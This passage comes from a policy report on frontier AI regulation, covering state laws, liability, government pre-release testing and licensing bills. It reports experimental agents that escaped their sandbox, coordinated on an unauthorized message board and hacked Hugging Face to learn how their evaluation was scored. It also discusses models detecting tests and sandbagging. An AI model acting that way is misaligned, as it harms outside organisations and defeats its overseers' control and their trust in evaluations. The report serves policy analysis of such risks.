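There is a reasonable case for this approach. The six companies have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Engineers who run a test environment know its weak points better than a legislature does, and they can change an internal standard in a week. The accord also covers models that access outside systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt, a problem the state definitions largely miss. A public promise may also have some legal force, because a company that misleads people about what it does can face penalties under consumer-protection law.

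However, self-policing is weakest when safety is expensive. Under the accord, an auditor's advice to delay a model goes to a committee of the company's own board, which must also consider competitors. Illinois will require companies to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Companies may also fail to act on good internal information. According to Basu's account of a New York Times report, it emerged on the day the accord was signed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

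The signatories disagree about what the accord achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", which fits better than David Sacks's presentation of it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A company that misses every deadline will face nothing worse than embarrassment, although the accord could establish useful habits and mentions that laws might eventually codify them.

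### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. Agents running on these models escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach its servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

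METR investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents attacked another company to do well on an evaluation.

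OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. According to Xinhua's *California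 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point that other laboratories share the problem, but they don't explain why OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim.

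### What each rule would have required

SB 53 was the only one of these rules in force in July, and it did not cover the break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. The experimental models may have fallen below the law's compute threshold. Even for a larger model, the definition of an incident would have been an obstacle, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

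Only the fourth event on the list, deception by a model, might apply. The state could argue that the agents secretly got around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that escaping is different from deceiving, and that an attack on one company did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same four events, so their shorter deadlines would have mattered only if the state won this argument.

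| Rule | Position in July 2026 | Report of the break-in | What else it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required | Fined OpenAI up to $1 million for breaking its framework, if the models were covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Probably not required | The same, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Newly signed | Probably not required | Sent an auditor to check whether OpenAI followed its framework |
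| White House Accord | Not yet signed | Not required | Committed OpenAI to controls against this kind of behavior |

The duty to follow a published framework looks more useful here than the duty to report incidents. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor its tests and failed to do so, that would be a violation even though nobody was hurt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had made a related complaint about the GPT-6 Astra release. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and did not, which may have broken SB 53.

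In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One simple change would be to make developers report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, whether or not it causes harm. Aviation regulators similarly collect reports of near misses, because near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The rule would produce some trivial reports, but even 80 reports from one company would be manageable, and officials would have seen the pattern without a subpoena.

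### Making developers pay for harm

Liability applies after harm occurs, when the person harmed sues and a court makes whoever is responsible pay. Developers who expect this have a reason to prevent the harm, and lawmakers don't have to decide in advance which safeguards developers need.

Under the law of negligence, the injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula. A precaution is reasonable if:

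B < p × L

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose that better monitoring costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million loss by ten percentage points. The expected saving is $10 million, so a company that goes without the monitoring is negligent. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some very dangerous activities and defective products, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. The court then doesn't have to decide how much care is enough, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

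Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed in June 2026, includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The first difficulty is often proving what caused the harm. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, the developer can argue that the attacker would have found the same advice in a library. If an agent causes the damage, responsibility might lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that wrote the software harness or the customer who gave the instructions. The RAISE Act expressly lets a large developer argue that somebody else was to blame. The developer also holds much of the evidence on its own computers.

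The Hugging Face case is unusually simple in this respect, because OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and was the only customer. Hugging Face could claim the cost of its investigation and repairs, but that is a small sum compared with the damage the same agents might have done to a hospital. The difficulty is that ordinary damages depend on the harm that occurred, so a developer that avoids serious harm only by luck pays very little.

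California's suit partly avoids this problem by relying on two older laws. Its public nuisance claim concerns a danger to the community as a whole, and a judge who accepts it can order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The other claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total for the two named defendants would be $400,000. If a court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

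Very large harms cause the opposite problem, because no company can pay for them. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is:

p × (L or W, whichever is smaller)

Here p is the chance of the disaster and W is what the company could pay. If p is 1%, the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and the company could pay $50 billion, then the expected harm is $10 billion but the company's expected payment is only $0.5 billion. Spending $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but would lose money for the shareholders. OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion doesn't solve this, because much of that value would disappear after a disaster. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "existential risks to humanity", for which nobody could collect damages.

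Compulsory insurance would help a little. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect the company and to charge more for careless testing. But insurers set prices from past losses, and the worst cases have none, so insurers would probably cap what they cover. Courts could also award extra damages for a near miss, in proportion to the harm that might easily have happened, although judges would have to guess how large that harm would have been.

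The new state laws do little to strengthen liability. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's legislators gave up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed. New York and Illinois don't let private individuals sue over violations of their new laws, although people can still sue under older ones. Liability is a useful addition for moderate harms with a clear cause, but a poor defense against catastrophes, where it matters most to take precautions beforehand.

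### The dispute over preemption

Congress could override all of these state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. In July 2025, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed an attempt to add a preemption clause to the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

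President Trump then tried to act without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that directed federal officials to work against state AI laws they saw as obstructing interstate commerce or conflicting with federal policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, and that companies should meanwhile assume the California and New York rules apply in full. The Federal Communications Commission had also suggested using its own powers to override state AI laws. Bonta and other attorneys general objected later in December, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

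The Great American AI Act has since returned the dispute to Congress, which alone can settle it with a general law. A federal statute could set minimum requirements and let states go further, or it could bar states from exceeding the federal requirements. It could also block state rules without putting much in their place, as the attorneys general fear.

Supporters of preemption are right that differing state laws raise costs. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and a developer can't easily train one model for Illinois and another for Texas. National security is also mainly a federal responsibility. But the three frontier laws are so similar that a company that complies with one already meets most of the requirements of the others. In anticipation of a federal system, New York and Illinois also allow their officials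 to accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules, though Illinois requires those rules to include outside audits. Illinois has itself used preemption to bar its cities from regulating frontier models.

A single federal law at least as strict as these would be better than fifty state laws. Preemption without such a law would remove the main American disclosure rules for frontier developers, though those that offer models in the EU would still have duties under its AI Act. A preemption clause that covered only laws written specifically for AI would override SB 53 but not California's suit, which relies on general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. A broader clause, covering any state claim about how a company develops AI, could end the suit as well.

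## Government testing before release

An outside auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety rules, but finding out what a model can do requires testing the model. Britain and the United States have each set up a body to do this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can require a company to provide a model for testing. Since June 2026 the United States has had a separate, formally voluntary review led by the National Security Agency (NSA).

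### How officials test a model

Testers usually access a model over the internet, much as paying customers do, but before it goes on sale. They ask the developer for a version with its safeguards switched off to learn what the model is capable of, then try to get around the safeguards on the normal version to learn what the public could get out of it. A very capable model can still be fairly safe to sell if its safeguards hold. Safeguards can't be relied on when anyone can download the model's weights, because users can train them away.

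The tests differ greatly in cost and realism:

- Question sets. The model answers hundreds of expert questions, for example about why a virology experiment failed. These tests are cheap, but a model may know the answers without being able to act on them.
- Agent tasks. The model gets tools and a goal, such as finding a flaw in a program, and software checks whether it succeeded.
- Cyber ranges. The AI Security Institute builds simulated networks of computers in which a model has to complete a whole attack, from first access to final target.
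- Human trials. Volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help. These are the slowest tests and the closest to real misuse.

A success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor harness or made too few attempts. Suppose that a model can break into a certain network 10% of the time. The chance that it fails 12 times in a row is:

0.9^12 ≈ 28%

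Testers who made 12 attempts would miss the danger more than a quarter of the time, while an attacker who made 20 would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### AISI and CAISI

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has had more than 100 technical staff since 2025. The Biden administration also announced an American institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Both governments later dropped "safety" from the names. The American institute recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most people still call it CAISI.

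| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Results | Publishes some, shares others privately | Had stopped publishing by August 2026 |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and many other leading laboratories later agreed to the same. A developer that receives a worrying result can fix the problem, delay the release or ignore the finding.

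The government hired a director for CAISI in April this year and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center no longer published its safety reports. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

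Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but when a center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened its findings.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Anthropic prompted the NSA's review in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but canceled the ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* that it was unclear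 at first how much this version differed from the May draft, and that its 30-day limit on government review was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

The text published in the Federal Register sets out this process:

1. Benchmarking. Security agencies build the classified hacking tests that define a "covered frontier model".
2. Designation. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The director of the NSA decides.
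3. Government access. The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. Early access for partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.
5. Public release. The order gives officials no power over this step. One clause rules out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

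The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, so the government's head start over the public can be longer. Officials can use that time to repair systems. The order also created a clearinghouse, in which the Treasury, other agencies and companies look for software flaws and distribute fixes. A hospital could then install a fix before a model that can find the flaw goes on sale. But the order contains no procedure for a model that turns out to be too dangerous to release.

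Even without the clause on licensing, Trump could not have used this order to impose a licensing system. According to the legal journal Just Security, he would have needed authority from a new or existing law, and courts would have stopped him without it.

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished in early August and invited companies to discuss it the next day, but a White House official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House still hadn't published it when CBS News checked again on 10 September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

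Large developers have an advantage because they have seen the framework, and a small company can't easily plan a release around rules it hasn't read. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left developers of open models out of its preview of the framework, and that groups on the left and right want the text published.

### Is the review really voluntary?

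On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a Senate bill that would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. They remarked in passing that this would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. They gave no examples, but there are several from the summer:

- 12 June: The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public altogether.
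- 26 June: OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).
- 8 July: The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, in the words of an Axios report.
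- Mid-July: Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who got early access to new models, a choice the companies used to make themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of the government changing a release. Altman had planned to open it to everyone on 26 June, so the government's request delayed the broad launch by at least 12 days. OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure, partly because security staff at ordinary companies could not use the model for defence in the meantime.

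In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that these steps together amount to "de facto licensing" and says experts across the political spectrum share this view. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the facts about GPT-5.6 don't depend on its account, because OpenAI and Altman announced the restriction themselves. Conner is probably right that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

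The White House told CNBC that it does not approve releases, which may be true in the narrow sense that no company needs a signed permit. But a company that refuses a request can't know what the government will do next. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Axios called it a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

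All of this happened before officials finished the framework in August. The evidence since then is thinner and concerns who controls testing. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October it moved to bring CAISI's senior staff under its own officials. Both are strong interventions, but neither proves that every new model now needs approval. Hashim and colleagues' remark fits what happened to GPT-5.6 better than what is known about this autumn. Companies can legally decline the review, but doing so would be very risky, because the government has already forced one of them to withdraw its best models within days of a launch.

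This uncertainty also gives officials room to favor some companies over others. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Because the standard is secret, a company would find it hard to prove that it was treated unfairly.

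### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's work on cyber ranges shows how much a good test can reveal and how quickly it goes out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The first version AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the later version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

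AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls. The designers had planted an attack route in the earlier range but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to find weaknesses the designers didn't know about. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run.

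| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. If its true success rate were under 78%, the chance of that result would be below 5%, though the model may still fail sometimes. Its median run cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

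Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's ranges also don't usually penalize a model for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access within minutes. The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a bank. It is more relevant to a thief who stole the weights, or to an agent that escaped its developer's control, because the public version's safeguards wouldn't restrain either one. The head start probably matters less than it seems, since GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same range.

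AISI concluded that the result supports the "critical" cybersecurity rating that OpenAI gave both models. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC used the result to tell British organizations to reassess their defenses. Both models were already on sale, so nobody used the published result to decide whether to release them. AISI will need a harder range, because a test that new models always pass can't show which is more dangerous.

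### What testing can miss

Some models notice when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. The Zero Energy result can't be dismissed on these grounds, because a model can't fake a break-in. Test awareness is a bigger problem for reassuring results, such as a finding that a model refuses to deceive its users or can't help with a weapon. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, but models also get better at recognizing tests.

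Thirty days is plenty of time for tests on a cyber range where each run takes hours, but too short for most trials with human volunteers, who have to be recruited, trained and supervised in a laboratory. Developers also keep changing their models, and Executive Order 14409 sets no rule for retesting a model that its developer continues to train. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between two versions with the same name, although with only ten attempts each, luck could explain much of the difference.

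Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI was still evaluating the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Under the order, a developer can show officials a model under development, but the 30 days are tied to when it plans to share the model with partners. A company could use a dangerous model in its own research for months without starting the 30-day period. This gap will grow as agents do more of the work of building new models.

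Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. AISI disclosed its own setup error, so readers could take it into account. If the NSA made a similar error in a classified test, a developer might have to hold back a harmless model, or the government might miss a dangerous one, and nobody outside would know why. Methods of attack need to stay secret because a detailed account could help criminals, but that doesn't justify withholding the rules of the review or the number of models reviewed.

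Both institutes also depend on developers' goodwill, because a developer that dislikes its results can stop cooperating. That gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with developers. AISI also depends on the US government. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026), citing Politico, reports that American officials wanted to secure their own country's systems before partners saw the models. AISI's December results show that the White House's request didn't end British access. But a country can't count on early warning if its access depends on another government's permission.

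Foreign developers of open-weight models have even less reason to take part. In 2025 tests, AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, and the gap had narrowed by February 2026. AISI cautions that they may not match more recent jumps at the frontier as quickly. If they do keep pace, an American review gives defenders some months to prepare before an unreviewed model has the same capabilities.

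### Proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) focuses on the NSA director, who both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

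This would reduce the risk of technical errors without making the tests public. It would do less to limit political pressure, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds these centers. The extra step would also use some of the 30 days.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to favor a friendly firm. The coalition that Stan describes wants the framework itself published, which would help small developers in a similar way. Neither change would make the tests more accurate or mandatory.

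The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that companies tell the government how they use AI internally to develop new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would at least learn which unreleased models companies were using for important work, though they would still have to test them. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. The evaluators would have more time and could observe a model during ordinary work, when it is less likely to detect that it is being tested.

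All of these proposals need people who can carry them out. Running a finished test is cheap, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy probably cost a few thousand dollars in computing. But designing the next range takes experts whom the laboratories also want to hire, and CAISI has $10 million a year for all its work. OpenAI itself has asked for more money and support for CAISI. Congress could provide the money through an ordinary budget, but it would have to pass a new law to make companies accept evaluators they don't want.

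## Licensing and the power to block a model

A developer can ignore the result of a government test unless a law lets officials act on it. The strongest such law requires a license, so the developer may not proceed until the state agrees. A weaker law lets the developer proceed unless an official blocks the model.

Licensing and a power to block differ most when officials do nothing, and the United States has used both for drugs. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled thalidomide, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. A busier or less stubborn reviewer would have let it through. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress then changed the rule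 so that companies have to wait for approval.

### Training, internal use and release

A state can require permission at three points:

- Before training. Thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist, so officials could check the data center's security first. But they would have no model to test, and would have to judge the developer's plans and record.
- Before internal use. Agents can escape from a company's computers, or take over much of its research, before any customer sees them.
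- Before release. Customers can misuse a model. Permission matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall a file that people have downloaded.

A license required only for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. A license for internal use might not have prevented it either, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and an applicant for a license would have to run much the same test. The rules would need to cover the test environment as well as the model.

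### Lessons from drugs and reactors

Drug companies must show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. They test it on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds or thousands of patients, and the FDA approves it for particular uses. AI developers could similarly start by releasing a model to a few trusted partners. But while the drug sold is the same as the drug tested, a developer can change a model every week, and a customer can put it in a better harness. Unlike a drug, a model can also detect that it is being tested.

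Trials also look for harms that are common enough to count. If none of n patients suffers a side effect, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about:

3 / n

For 3,000 patients, that is 1 in 1,000. Agents that carry out millions of tasks a day need a far lower failure rate. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks end in an escape, testers would need 30 million realistic runs with no escapes.

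Nuclear licensing is in some ways a closer match, because it starts before the reactor is built. An American power company has traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and federal inspectors work at the plant full time. But a reactor, unlike a model, stays where it was built, and engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail and what would happen next, which nobody can yet do for a neural network.

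Critics of licensing point out that U.S. federal regulators approved no new nuclear reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but the regulators' incentives probably contributed. Voters blame regulators for accidents but rarely for plants that were never built. Officials who licensed AI models would have the same incentives.

### The bills before Congress

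Members of Congress proposed licensing before the incidents of 2026. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met the safety criteria of an Energy Department program, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

Three newer bills now matter more. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and a dash marks a point their comparison omits. Entries marked "July" come from the earlier text of Trahan's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives'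 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which her revision may have changed.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
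| Standard to meet | Government safety standards | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | No binding federal standard. July: benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Power to block | Commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | No release without approval | Government can block dangerous models. July: only if catastrophe is imminent |
| Liability | Developers pay for unintended actions their models take against others | – | July: fines of up to $1 million a day, and verifiers largely immune from lawsuits |
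| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Start | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | – | July: most duties after one year |

Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the strict sense. The SAFE AI Act combines compulsory standards with a power to block. The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers instead of the models.

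The July text shows how that last system could work. A developer counts as "very large" if, over three years, it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Such a developer must hire a verifier and give it access to its records, staff and systems. The verifier reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

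The secretary can then suspend all or part of a model's development, internal use or release. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and normally covers fine-tuned versions. It must name the model, describe the danger and state the conditions for ending the suspension. A final order must also give the factual basis in writing. Anthropic got much less than this when export controls forced it to withdraw its models in June. LawAI, a legal research group, has criticized the government for improvising with "no due process for the affected company", and wants Congress to legislate.

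The July text would also have handled the Hugging Face break-in better than the state laws did, because it would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it hurt no one. But it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. They should instead be able to lower it, because Anthropic can advance the frontier with fewer operations.

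Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September, including a "duty of care" that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block certain models, though companies could contest a block in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

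One advantage of a duty of care over a license is that Congress doesn't have to define "safe" first. The company has to keep up with good practice as it changes. The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what the duty requires until an official or a judge decides. The senators also disagreed about who would run the tests, and the talks had stalled by 29 September, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

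### One model under the SAFE AI Act

Suppose the whole SAFE AI Act is in force and a large developer is training a model called Heron. The model and its test results are invented.

1. Notice. Government evaluators already work inside the company, so they would probably learn about Heron while it was still in training. CAISI may also have set bounds on how fast the company's models can improve.
2. First test. The evaluators test Heron before the company's own staff can put it to work. It gives little help with biological weapons, but escapes from its sandbox in 2 of 50 runs.
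3. Repair. The company closes the hole and retrains the model. Heron now escapes in none of 50 runs. By the formula above, its true escape rate could still be as high as 6%.
4. Internal use. If the evaluators accept this result, the company can use Heron in its research. CAISI can require people to keep meaningful oversight of that work.
5. Second test. Before release, the evaluators check what customers could do with Heron and whether its safeguards hold.
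6. Release or refusal. Heron goes on sale if it meets the government's standards and the commerce secretary doesn't block it. If the secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous, it stays inside the company or goes back for repair.
7. Afterwards. The company reports incidents, and the secretary can still issue an emergency order. If Heron breaks into another firm's servers without instructions, the developer has to pay for the damage.

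The third step is the hardest. Whether a possible 6% escape rate is acceptable depends on what Heron could do after escaping, and there are no standards yet for deciding this. The sixth step gives great power to one political appointee. A president who wanted to help a friendly company, or hurt a hostile one, would only need to pressure the secretary. Written reasons and quick access to a court would limit this, though if a company takes six months to win its case, its model may be out of date by then.

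### What an 18-month delay means

Even if Congress moved quickly and President Trump signed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would not start until 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends.

Models would change a great deal in the meantime. If the length of task that they can finish doubles every d months, it grows over 18 months by a factor of:

2^(18/d)

At the recent pace measured by METR, doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 23-fold in 18 months. The length of OpenAI's own research tasks doubled about every five months, which implies 12-fold growth, from 2¼ hours to about 27 hours. Even at the slower 2019 to 2025 pace, doubling every 196 days, growth would be nearly sevenfold. OpenAI also hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the act's rules on human oversight of AI research would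 arrive nine months after the system they most concern.

The delay would give officials time to write standards and find people able to apply them. Some of the work could go faster, though. The July FRONTIER text gives officials 180 days to issue their first rules. Congress could require companies to start reporting their models and admitting evaluators after six months, and have the power to enforce detailed standards start later.

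The emergency power would help during the wait, but only if the secretary knew when to use it. Without evaluators inside the companies, the secretary would depend on voluntary tests, whistleblowers and the companies themselves. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, so its own reports would not have helped much in the first few days.

### Objections and replies

Large companies can afford licensing lawyers and small ones often can't, so a licensing requirement may protect the large companies it was meant to restrain. The July FRONTIER text avoids much of this problem by requiring verification only from the handful of "very large" developers. Keeping the regulator independent is harder. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Private verifiers have a similar problem, because developers hire them and will prefer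 lenient ones. Officials could revoke the license of a verifier that passed unsafe models, but the same text shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, which removes another reason to be strict.

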